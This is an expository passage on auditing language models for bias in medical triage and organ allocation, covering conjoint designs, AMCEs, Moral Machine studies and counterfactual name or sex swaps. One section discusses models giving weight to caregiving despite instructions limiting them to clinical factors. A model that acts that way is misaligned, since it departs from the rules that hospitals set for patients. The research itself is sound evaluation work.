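| Patient A | Patient B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
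|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, no children, 2 drinks | 55, two children, 2 drinks | 100% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, one child, no drinks | 32, two children, no drinks | 100% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 32, two children, no drinks | 18, no children, no drinks | 100% | 80% | 3% | 97% |
| 32, one child, 1 drink | 32, two children, 2 drinks | 100% | 2% | 82% | 0% |
| 90, no children, no drinks | 32, no children, 2 drinks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

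When nothing else differed, most people favoured the patient with more children, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the one with fewer. GPT-4o always favoured the patient with more children in these cases, but it always chose a childless 18-year-old over a 32-year-old with two children. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always chose the 32-year-old.

Some of these preferences depended on how the questions were presented. Dickerson and colleagues reran the questions without showing the model its earlier answers, and again with the two patients' descriptions in the opposite order. Either change made Claude 3.5 Haiku switch its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Across the models, almost all the switches came in pairs where the number of children differed, so Claude's apparent preference for smaller families may be due in large part to how the questions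 were arranged.

The models also answered far more uniformly than the human sample. The less popular patient in each pair got 17.3% of the human answers but only 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from each model. This compares many people with one model asked many times, and one person asked 60 times might answer just as uniformly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so patients would experience that uniformity.

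### Fixing on one feature

In a second experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first but made exceptions, sometimes choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that chatbots focus on a single factor where people balance several.

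That contrast is slightly overstated. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about similar kidney choices, in which eight participants decided hard cases by one prominent feature. One of them hesitated between a patient with a dependent and 10 years to live and a patient with no dependents and 20 years to live, then chose the patient with more years. The models' priorities also changed with the procedure. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were not shown their earlier answers, they stopped treating drinking as the most important factor and always chose the younger patient.

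A third set of questions stated how many years each patient would gain from the kidney. When one patient was better on every feature, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models chose the same patient. When the features conflicted, most models often disagreed with the majority of people. The models gave more weight to years gained and to working hours after the transplant, while people gave more to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Disagreeing with the majority is not necessarily a fault, since years gained is a medical benefit that many ethicists would count. Working hours, however, come close to the "social worth" that Seattle's committees were criticised for using.

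Age can also weigh against clinical facts when the notes are real. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* had a language model pick the sicker of two children from their emergency records. The model was right nearly 90% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when the adolescent was sicker. The clinicians who set the urgency levels presumably knew that infants can deteriorate quickly, so that risk probably doesn't justify the model's errors.

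### Who wants to toss a coin

The human answers came from earlier surveys, including one in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). In a pilot with 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney, 62 people could choose a coin toss and another 60 had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin toss in 275 of 930 answers (29.6%).

Many people who tossed the coin leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it. Those forced to choose gave the kidney to the more popular patient in 751 of 900 answers (83.4%). At that rate, the group with the coin would have given that patient 776 kidneys in its 930 answers if it had been forced to choose. It gave the patient 581 without tossing, so the other 195 would have come from its 275 tosses. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people would therefore have picked the more popular patient in about 71% of the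 cases where they tossed the coin.

The models rarely tossed the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models rarely chose those either.

This seems to conflict with the later finding by Hosseini and colleagues that models usually draw lots between patients who differ only in past behaviour. They argue that models decide readily when patients differ in something like age, and draw lots when patients differ only in something the models exclude from the decision. That is plausible, but the two studies used different generations of models, with only Llama 3.3 70B in both, so a change in the models could account for part of the difference.

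A low rate of coin tosses is also not always a defect. Few ethicists would want a lottery between a 32-year-old and a 90-year-old, so a confident answer from a model in that case is not an oversight. The human rate is a good target for imitating people, but a hospital would want a coin toss when its own criteria leave a tie.

### Training on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to make models decide more like people by *fine-tuning* them, or training them further on a small set of examples. They used 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested four small open models on ten later decisions from the same people. The best result came from Qwen 3 14B, whose accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7% when the choice was between two patients, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when a coin toss was also allowed. A simple decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no rules, reached 77.6% and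 64.4% respectively.

After training, the models tossed coins more often, but usually not in the cases where the person had. More than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to toss in more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed. Such a model would be of little use to a hospital that wants it to hesitate in the right cases.

The fine-tuned models also chose patients with fewer dependents less often, as the human participants did. Fetzer notes that the participants had no specified medical training. Whether this change counts as an improvement depends on the hospital's triage rule. If the rule allows only clinical factors, this fine-tuning would train the model to break it.

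### Breaking a rule without being biased against a group

Age and dependents are disputed triage criteria, so a shift towards caregivers is not evidence of prejudice in the way a shift towards one race would be. GPT-5-mini could be applying a principle that some ethics committees would endorse.

A model that favours caregivers could still be disobeying its instructions. This requires a separate test from group bias, but one that is in one respect easier, because the experimenter doesn't have to decide whether caregivers deserve priority. They only need to know which factors the hospital allowed and whether a forbidden one changed the answer. GPT-5-mini's shift towards the minority patient raises concerns about both group bias and disobedience, while its shift towards the caregiver raises only the concern about disobedience. If the hospital had told the model to consider dependents, the same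 caregiver preference would be correct, and ignoring dependents would be an error.

How clearly the models disobeyed the instructions from Gibson and colleagues is debatable. "Focused on" clinical considerations is weaker than "limited to" them, and the prompt listed success rates, expected outcomes and severity only as examples of clinical factors. The next message then gave a social detail under the heading "Additional information", which a reasonable assistant might take as permission to use it. A stricter test would name the only factors allowed, state that everything else in the file is irrelevant, and give the rule for near-ties. If the caregiver still gained an advantage, it would be hard to argue that the model had followed its instructions.

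A preference for caregivers can also hide group bias if the model applies it unevenly, for example by crediting a mother's caring responsibilities but overlooking a father's. Gibson and colleagues varied caregiving and sex separately, so their finding that sex alone had no effect doesn't rule this out. To test for it, an experimenter would have to compare male and female caregivers with the same clinical prospects. A preference applied evenly would still help women more often wherever women do more of the caring. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the hospital accepts caregiving as a criterion.

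A hospital that doesn't accept dependents as a triage criterion can remove family details from the file before the model sees it, which is simpler than writing better instructions. Age is much harder to remove, because the model needs it to interpret symptoms and estimate survival. The hospital has to rely on the model to use age for those purposes and ignore it otherwise.

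## Conjoint experiments that estimate the weight of each attribute

A *conjoint experiment* varies many attributes at random so that the experimenter can estimate the effect of each separately. If one of them is the chance of survival, the experimenter can express the weight of race or age in percentage points of that chance. Gandhi and Balas varied eight attributes at once, but their patients didn't differ medically, so their results can't show how large a difference in the chance of survival would outweigh the model's preferences.

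### Building the experiment

Suppose the hospital with one free intensive-care bed runs a conjoint experiment on its model. The hospital first chooses attributes and the values each can take, called *levels*. Patients have a 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70% chance of surviving if given the bed. They are Black or white, male or female, and 30, 50 or 70 years old, with or without young children. These levels combine to make 120 possible patients.

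A computer draws each attribute independently and at random. Unlike in hospital records, Black and white patients then have the same survival chances, ages and families on average, so none of these can explain a gap in how often the model picks them.

The computer then pairs the patients. The model sees each pair in both orders, which stops listing order from favouring either race, and names one patient each time. Finally, the hospital fits a paired logistic regression to the choices:

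log-odds of picking the first patient = α + β_S(S₁ − S₂) + β_G(G₁ − G₂) + similar terms for the other attributes

S₁ and S₂ are the two patients' survival chances in percentage points, and G is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a white one. The constant α measures the position effect. Each β is the amount that one unit of advantage adds to the log-odds of a patient being chosen. Fitting the equation means finding the values of α and the βs that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences within a pair enter the equation, so a pair of 70-year-olds doesn't help estimate the weight of age.

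### Average marginal component effects

Raw coefficients are a poor way to compare models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a conjoint audit of language models choosing hotels, points out that the size of a coefficient depends on how random the answers are as well as on the model's priorities. Two models with the same priorities can therefore have different coefficients, and so can one model at two *temperatures*, the setting that controls randomness. For this reason, the audit reports each effect as a change, in percentage points, in a hotel's chance of being chosen.

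The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits to a 2014 article by Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto. For a level ℓ of some attribute, compared with a reference level ℓ₀, it is

AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = average over a of [Y(ℓ, a) − Y(ℓ₀, a)]

Here a stands for all the patient's other attributes, and Y is the chance that the model picks such a patient, averaged over the possible opponents. The AMCE is the change in a patient's chance of getting the bed when white is changed to Black, averaged over every kind of patient in the experiment. When the attributes are independent, the difference between the two groups' selection rates estimates it. If the model picks 55% of the Black patients and 45% of the white ones, the estimated AMCE is 10 percentage points.

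Those two percentages are *marginal means*. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines a marginal mean as the favourability of profiles with a given feature, ignoring all their other features. Marginal means are harder to misread because they need no reference level. Suppose an experiment with three equally common groups gives marginal means of 44% for white patients, 52% for Black patients and 54% for Asian patients. The AMCE of being Black is then +8 if the reference is white and −2 if it is Asian. A report could accurately say that the model favours Black patients or disfavours them, and a reader who overlooked the reference level would be misled by either statement.

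How patients are paired also affects the size of an AMCE. In the hospital's experiment, half the pairs contain two patients of the same race, and one of them has to be passed over. A model that always picked the Black patient from a mixed pair would therefore have an AMCE of only 50 points. If every pair were mixed, its AMCE would be 100.

### The price of a label in points of survival

Suppose the hospital's regression gives 0.08 log-odds for each percentage point of survival and 0.40 for being Black. Being Black then counts as much as 0.40 ÷ 0.08 = 5 percentage points of survival. If listing order had no effect, the model would choose equally often between Ms Reed, who is Black and has a 60% chance of survival, and Ms Lane, who is white and has a 65% chance. If their chances were also equal, Ms Reed would get the bed about 60% of the time.

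The ratio solves the problem with raw coefficients, because randomness affects both coefficients equally. If the hospital lowered the temperature until both doubled, Reed would win 69% of even contests instead of 60%, but the label would still be worth five points. Measuring in points also allows rough comparisons with other experiments. In the trials by Gibson and colleagues, being a caregiver seemed to be worth between 6 and about 12 points of success in GPT-5-mini's decisions.

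The calculation assumes that every percentage point of survival counts the same, so that moving from 50% to 55% matters as much as moving from 65% to 70%. The hospital can check this by estimating a separate effect for each survival level. The calculation also assumes that the model trades survival off against race. A model might instead always pick the patient with the better chance and use race only to break ties. Logistic regression has no finite survival coefficient for such a model, and the experiment can show only that the race label is worth less than the smallest survival gap tested. The experiment should therefore include gaps of one or two points.

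Both coefficients are estimates, so the ratio r = β_G ÷ β_S needs an interval. A standard approximation, the *delta method*, gives its standard error:

SE(r) ≈ (1 ÷ β_S) × √(SE_G² + r² × SE_S² − 2r × Cov)

SE_G and SE_S are the standard errors of the two coefficients, and Cov is their covariance, which regression software reports. With 1,000 independent choices and little influence from the other attributes, the hospital's design would give standard errors of about 0.098 for race and 0.0075 for survival. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 2.5 to 7.5 points, with most of that uncertainty coming from the race coefficient. Narrowing the interval to 4–6 points would take about 6,200 choices, or about 3,300 if every pair had one Black and one white patient.

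The approximation is unreliable when the survival coefficient is close to zero, because dividing by a number that might be zero can produce almost any value. An alternative is to draw many random samples of the experiment's pairs, with replacement, recalculate the ratio for each sample, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the ratios. Each sample should keep all the answers about one pair together, because those answers are not independent.

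Detecting a small AMCE also takes a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of race, the hospital would need about 9,800 independent choices, compared with about 1,600 for a 5-point effect. The hotel audit could detect effects of roughly 1.8 to 2.9 points. It also set a sensible standard for claiming that an attribute has *no* effect, which is that two tests must show that the AMCE is above −1.5 points and below +1.5. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss real effects. A hospital might want tighter limits than a travel company.

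All these figures assume that the experimenter fixed the number of choices in advance. Answers from language models cost little, so experimenters may be tempted to keep adding batches until a result looks clear, which makes false findings much more common. "Anytime-valid" methods use wider intervals that remain valid whenever the experimenter stops.

### Age, sex, status and numbers in the Moral Machine

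Most conjoint evidence on language models and life-and-death choices comes from hypothetical car crashes. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), website visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The experiment varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. If the young and the old were always on opposite sides, this means visitors spared the young about three times in four.

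Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models the same kind of dilemma and found that they broadly agreed with people but made more uncompromising choices. The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. The table gives some of the models' rounded AMCEs in percentage points. A negative number means the model leaned the other way.

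| Preference | People | Some of the models |
|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 60 to 70 | GPT-4: over 90; o1-mini: about 100; PaLM 2: −30 |
| Young over old | 50 | Most GPT-4o versions: 20; later GPT-3.5 versions: about 0 |
| Women over men | 10 | Most GPT-4o versions: 10; GPT-4: 40; Claude 3 Opus: 70 |
| High status over low | 30 | Gemma 7B: 30; Claude 3 Opus: −30 |

The models agreed most on saving more lives. Several favored women far more strongly than people did. Claude 3 Opus reversed the human preference on status, which resembles the penalty for high-status jobs that Gandhi and Balas found in an OpenAI model. All of these models are now several generations old, and updates changed the results. GPT-3.5's preference for women fell from 50 points in March 2023 to 20 in January 2024. Asking a model to play a persona, especially a political one, also changes its choices in these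 dilemmas, as it did when Ayoub and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Democratic and Republican doctors.

A larger study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), tested 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It calculated each configuration's distance from people by squaring the gap between the model's AMCE and the human one for each of the nine factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. Larger models were closer to people, but a tenfold increase in parameters cut the distance by only about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, particularly the small ones, while release date made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for size.

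This distance is a poor guide to group bias. It would be 0.6 both for a model that differed from people by 60 points on sex alone and for one that differed by 20 points on all nine factors. Closeness to people is also the wrong target for a hospital, because people favoured executives over homeless people. Based on the rounded human figures, a model that ignored age, sex and status but matched people on the other six factors would be 0.59 away from them. That is about as far as the best version of GPT-4 in the earlier study, which strongly favoured women and was 0.6 away.

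An AMCE near 100 means that the model decides the same way nearly every time, not that its preference is strong. Even a slight preference can produce this result if the model's answers contain little randomness. The human figure averages over millions of people who disagree with one another. In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), adding randomness inside the models as they answered brought their choices significantly closer to human ones. Some of the gap between models and humans may therefore reflect overconfident answers more than different values.

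### Why crashes are weak evidence about hospitals

The people in front of the car have no diagnosis, prognosis or level of urgency. The car kills everyone it hits and no one else, so the accepted triage criteria are missing or equal, and the model has little to base its choice on except the characters' ages, sexes and occupations. That resembles a tie-break test, but with extra features that play no part in triage, such as whether the victims were jaywalking and whether the car would have to swerve. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that not every scenario includes every feature, so the AMCEs also average over quite different kinds of dilemma.

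The two settings also have different rules. Awad and colleagues describe German guidelines for automated vehicles that prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. In a hospital, age can be a legitimate predictor of survival. A model that had learned both sets of rules might reasonably use age in hospital triage and ignore it in driving decisions.

Ng and Kasneci (2026) provide direct evidence that models' preferences don't carry over from one setting to another. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, they turned the crash dilemmas into choices about whom a robot should help first, and collected 57,600 decisions from four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In one dilemma, either a chief executive or a homeless patient could have a rehabilitation session after surgery. GPT-4o picked the homeless patient in all 100 runs in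 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompt style. In another, the last rebooked ticket could go to a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, and GPT-4o picked the celebrity in all 100 runs in 14 of the 16 combinations.

Ng and Kasneci always listed the higher-status person first, so a position effect could have inflated the preference for the celebrity, but it could not by itself have produced opposite answers. The reversal makes it hard to predict a model's behaviour at a bedside from its behaviour at a pedestrian crossing. It does not establish a general rule that models favour the poor in care and the famous in transport, because they used only one scenario for each combination of setting and dilemma, and a homeless patient differs from an ordinary traveller in more than status. Preferences about age were just as changeable. In Chinese, most of the results strongly favoured the young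 in the care scenario but leaned towards the old in the services scenario.

### Fifteen candidates for a kidney

*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used real American transplant records instead of invented patients. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on 20 donated kidneys, each with 15 candidates. All the candidates had a compatible blood type and were close enough to the donor in height and weight. In one task the model chose a single candidate, and in another it ranked all 15. Murray and colleagues shuffled each list three times and ran each order five times.

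To compare groups across whole rankings, they used *Borda scores* from voting theory. With 15 candidates, first place earns 14 points, second place 13, and so on down to 0 for last place. The average across all candidates is always 7, and each point equals one place in the queue. If women average 7.5 and men 6.5, women rank one place higher on average. Counting only first places would miss the high ranking of a group that usually came second but never first.

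They then repeated both tasks without the candidates' blood type, height and weight. Each cell of the table gives a group's average score with all the facts, followed by its average without those three.

| Group (candidates) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (204) | 6.93 → 6.63 | 6.95 → 6.72 | 6.71 → 7.00 |
| Women (96) | 7.16 → 7.78 | 7.14 → 7.58 | 7.64 → 6.99 |
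| White (123) | 6.30 → 6.38 | 6.53 → 6.33 | 6.51 → 6.94 |
| Black (90) | 7.47 → 7.12 | 7.12 → 7.21 | 7.03 → 6.58 |
| Hispanic (60) | 8.07 → 7.39 | 7.69 → 7.69 | 7.34 → 8.09 |
| Asian (25) | 5.96 → 8.35 | 6.71 → 7.58 | 8.25 → 5.96 |

Murray and colleagues conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the medical facts were missing. Their averages support this for Claude and GPT-4o but show the reverse for Gemini, which ranked Asian candidates more than two places lower. Someone may have swapped the labels on Gemini's two sets of results, since reversing them would make the results fit the conclusion. The direction of Gemini's shift is unknown until someone checks the labels.

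Even the clear shifts cannot be read as direct effects of sex or race, because the patients' attributes were not randomised. The women and men on a real waiting list may differ in age, time waited and distance from the donor, all of which were still in the models' input. Withholding height and weight also removes information that differs between the sexes. If a model had favoured candidates close to the donor's size, losing that information could move women up or down without any change in how it treated the word "female". Blood type can also affect rankings among compatible candidates. For one kidney, all three models ranked the two candidates with type AB blood last, perhaps because people with that type can accept a kidney from any donor and so have more chances later. A counterfactual swap, which changes only a patient's sex or ethnicity, would separate these explanations from a direct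 effect.

Average ranks can also hide a large change in who would get the kidney. With all the facts, Claude chose a white candidate for 121 of its 300 single picks, close to the white share of the list. Without them, it chose a white candidate only 49 times, yet the average Borda score of white candidates barely changed. The single pick was a separate task, so some of the difference between the two measures may come from the wording of the question. The drop of 72 picks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each kidney accounts for 15 picks, so the drop amounts to about five kidneys going to someone else.

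Murray and colleagues tried a version of the score that gives more weight to the top of the list, with about 8 points for second place instead of 13. This changed the direction of the shift for Hispanic candidates. Any scoring rule depends on a judgement about how much second place is worth, and it may be worth very little when there is only one kidney to allocate.

### What the averages conceal

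Opposite effects can cancel in an AMCE, as they did in the hypothetical start-up that favoured young men and older women. The hospital can estimate the effect of race separately for women and men, but showing that the two effects differ takes about four times as many choices as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The same problem arises when the weight of survival depends on the patient's race.

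An attribute's AMCE can change with the mix of other attributes, even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might pick the patient with the better survival chance whenever the gap is at least 10 points, and otherwise pick the Black patient. If every patient in the experiment has a survival chance of either 50% or 90%, survival decides half the pairs, and the AMCE of being Black is 25 points. If the chances are all between 68% and 72%, race decides every pair in which only one patient is Black, and the AMCE is 50 points. An experimenter who wants to know what would happen in a particular hospital should draw the survival chances from that hospital's patients.

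Rankings of attributes by importance have the same weakness, because they depend on the range of values tested. The hotel audit calculates each attribute's share of importance by dividing the spread of its AMCEs by the total spread for all attributes. In a triage experiment, survival would therefore get a much larger share if patients' chances ranged from 10% to 90% than if the range were narrow, and the narrow range would make race look more important to the same model.

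Independent randomisation also creates implausible patients. The full set of combinations that Gandhi and Balas used includes 90-year-olds in hourly service jobs, and the hospital's experiment would include 70-year-old women with young children. A model may treat such a description as a mistake or make an odd inference, for example that the children are really grandchildren, and its answer still counts towards the average. Removing the least plausible combinations helps, but it makes the attributes correlated. If no 70-year-old in the experiment has young children, a simple comparison of patients with and without young children is partly a comparison of younger and older patients, and the regression has to separate the effects of age and having young children.

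The coefficients don't show whether the model *should* use a criterion. For example, the model might give having young children and being Black the same weight as a five-point difference in the chance of survival. Arizona's 2020 standards would have allowed having young children to break a tie, but not to outweigh a better chance of survival, while American civil-rights law forbids giving any weight to being Black.

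## Whether the same clinical findings earn the same priority in every group

The hospital's conjoint regression gave survival the same weight for every patient, 0.08 log-odds per percentage point. A real model may treat groups differently in two ways. It may apply a *constant shift*, adding or subtracting a fixed amount for the patient's group regardless of the clinical facts. Or it may have a *difference in weight*, treating clinically tied patients alike but giving a clinical advantage more weight when a member of one group has it.

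Suppose each percentage point of survival advantage adds 0.08 to the log-odds that a model chooses Ms Lane, who is white, but only 0.05 to the log-odds that it chooses Ms Reed, who is Black. A ten-point advantage then adds 0.8 for Lane and 0.5 for Reed, so the model chooses Lane 69% of the time when she is ten points ahead and Reed 62% of the time when she is. Reed would need a 16-point advantage to be chosen as often as Lane is with ten.

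The table compares this with a constant shift, where the model gives survival a weight of 0.08 for both women but always adds 0.3 log-odds for Lane.

| Survival advantage | Different weights: Lane wins with it | Different weights: Reed wins with it | Constant shift: Lane wins with it | Constant shift: Reed wins with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a tie) | 50% | 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 10 points | 69% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
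| 20 points | 83% | 73% | 87% | 79% |

With a ten-point advantage, Reed wins 62% of choices whether the fault is a constant shift or a difference in weight, so that result alone doesn't show which fault is present. A tie-break test would quickly detect the constant shift but miss the difference in weight, because a tie has no advantage for the weight to multiply.

Ties can reveal a difference in weight if the model scores each patient's chance of survival separately, rather than the gap between the two patients' chances. Suppose each percentage point above 50% adds 0.08 to a white patient's score and 0.05 to a Black patient's, and each point below 50% subtracts the same amount. Ties at 50% are still split evenly, but Lane wins 65% of ties at 70%, and Reed wins 65% of ties at 30%. An experimenter who averaged over all the ties would again find no difference between the groups.

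The direct test varies which patient is ahead and by how much, then compares the slopes. If the pairs are split equally among ties, pairs with the white patient 20 points ahead, and pairs with the Black patient 20 points ahead, about 1,850 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between slopes of 0.08 and 0.05.

### Redefining merit to suit the candidate

People sometimes change the weight of a criterion to suit the person they already prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to judge male and female applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. The judges decided that the job required whichever credentials the man had, although they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. For a job as a professor of women's studies,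 they favoured the woman instead. The favouritism disappeared when the judges had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

A triage model could favor white patients by switching between two accepted criteria. Suppose Lane, who is white, is more likely to survive, and Reed, who is Black, is more urgently ill. The model gives Lane the bed because of her better chances. In the next case, the white patient is more urgently ill and the Black patient has the better chances, and the model gives the white patient the bed because of her urgency. An auditor who read either decision alone would find an accepted criterion correctly stated. The auditor would find the fault only by swapping the two patients' races and running the case again.

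A hospital can also apply Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy to triage by fixing the weights of urgency and survival before the model assesses any patients. The model could still score the same symptoms as more urgent in one group than in another, which is the problem most medical studies look for. Those studies have the model score patients one at a time, so they can't show whether it switches criteria when choosing between competing patients.

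### One case under many descriptions

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases. They gave nine other models 24 versions of each case, one with no social description and 23 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models decided whether the case was urgent, what tests the patient needed, where to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. The published version, which used the 1,000 cases mentioned earlier, produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

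In the 2024 version, labels such as Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender raised urgency only slightly, by 1.5 to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the nine models. For mental health assessments, the largest rise was 32 points. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced scans, while low-income patients more often got no further tests.

The bias a researcher measures depends on which versions of a case are compared. One case described a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Without a label, the models mostly didn't recommend a mental health assessment. At least five of the nine switched to recommending one when the case described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, but at least five also did so when it described the patient as heterosexual. A reader who finds a patient's sexual orientation in a note about back pain may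 assume it is there for a reason. Part of the effect therefore came from mentioning the subject at all, and a comparison with an unlabelled patient can't separate that part from bias against a group. Mentioning the subject doesn't explain the whole effect, since Omar and colleagues report that LGBTQIA+ patients also got these recommendations about 32% more often than heterosexual ones.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by labelling every patient. They started with 205 real emergency patients, dropped those whose records were mostly empty, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level to all 2,280 versions. Race made a statistically clear difference in five models. Sex did so in three, GPT-4o mini and two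 versions of Claude 3, which all rated women as more urgent than men.

Lee and colleagues found the largest gaps when they looked at race and sex together. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, which is about two thirds of a level less urgent for the men. It rated white women 0.29 of a level more urgent than white men but made no distinction between Black women and Black men, so its average sex gap would not have described white or Black patients well.

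White men had the least urgent average in only three of the seven models, including one tie with Asian men, so Lee and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusion that white men came last in every model. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, white men had the second most urgent average of all 12 groups, although the differences between groups in that model were small enough to be chance.

### Random changes and changes in one direction

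Young and Matthews swapped patients' genders and first names and measured how often a model's answer changed, but that rate could not show whether the changes hurt women. So they also divided how often the female version got the less urgent level by how often the male version did. They call this a ratio of undertriage, although it compares a model's two answers without establishing which was correct. If the changes were random, the ratio would be close to 1.

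The ratio does not measure how many patients are affected. The net disadvantage to women is the share of pairs in which the woman received lower priority minus the share in which the man did. It equals the share of changed pairs multiplied by (ratio − 1) ÷ (ratio + 1).

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Female-to-male ratio | Net disadvantage to women, per 100 pairs | Pairs with different levels after removing name, gender and age |
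|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

The two versions of a case differed only in name and gender, so with those details removed, as in the last column, the model should have received the same text twice. Any remaining disagreement is then inconsistency in the model's answers to identical text. Young and Matthews treat this column as a test of whether hiding a patient's identity reduces bias, and conclude that it did not for some models. The column can also serve as a repeat-run baseline, and it suggests that Nemotron's 43.8% is mostly or entirely noise. Young and Matthews ran a separate repeat test only on Gemini, and its answer changed in 2 of 499 cases.

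DeepSeek's answers changed about as often with the patient's gender hidden as with it shown, so the share of changed pairs gives no sign of bias. The direction of the changes does, because when the answers differed, women were more likely to get the lower priority if gender was shown. The ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 when gender was hidden.

As a second baseline, Young and Matthews used a *placebo swap*, replacing some names with others of the same race and gender, for example Keisha with Aaliyah. This changed DeepSeek's triage level in 9.9% of cases, with a ratio of 1.02. Changing the gender but keeping the name changed it in 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57. So most of the changes would have happened with any small edit, and the gender label mainly affected their direction. The comparison is less reliable for Gemini, because its placebo and original answers came from different computing services.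 That may be why changing only the name altered more of its answers (18.5%) than changing name and gender together (11.7%).

Young and Matthews also removed names and genders from DeepSeek's cases but kept ages. This left a ratio of 1.25, and they conclude that age accounted for the remaining bias. That is hard to accept, because they compared each altered case with its original, and both give the same age. The original still stated the gender, so the remaining gap may just reflect what the original contained.

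Lee and colleagues found smaller group differences when models were asked to reason step by step, but four of the five models in EQUITRIAGE changed their answers far more often. The studies' different measures partly explain this apparent conflict, because random changes cancel out in Lee and colleagues' averages but add up in EQUITRIAGE's count of changed pairs. However, DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women also rose from 4.4 to 8.6 per 100 pairs when it reasoned step by step, which the difference in measures doesn't explain.

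The female-to-male ratio also varied with the patient's age:

| Model | 18 to 44 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

Gemini slightly favoured women among younger patients and clearly disadvantaged them among older ones. Young and Matthews point out that human heart care has the opposite pattern. In one large American study, women under 50 who had heart attacks died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age, and the gap closed in old age. An auditor who looked only for this familiar human bias would have tested younger patients and missed that Gemini disadvantaged older women.

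### Children's cases in open models

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They took 352 records of children's emergency visits and added one line to each, giving a detail such as the child's race, insurance or housing. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore these details.

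The researchers first ran each model five times on the same cases. Seven models gave identical answers every time. One, a small medical model called MedGemma-4B-PT, was consistent in only 3.7% of cases, and they dropped it. Many studies omit this sensible check. But a model that gives the same answers to identical text may still change them when any line is added, even a harmless one. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT gave the same answers in all five runs, yet it changed its answer 72% of the time when the added line gave the child's race or language.

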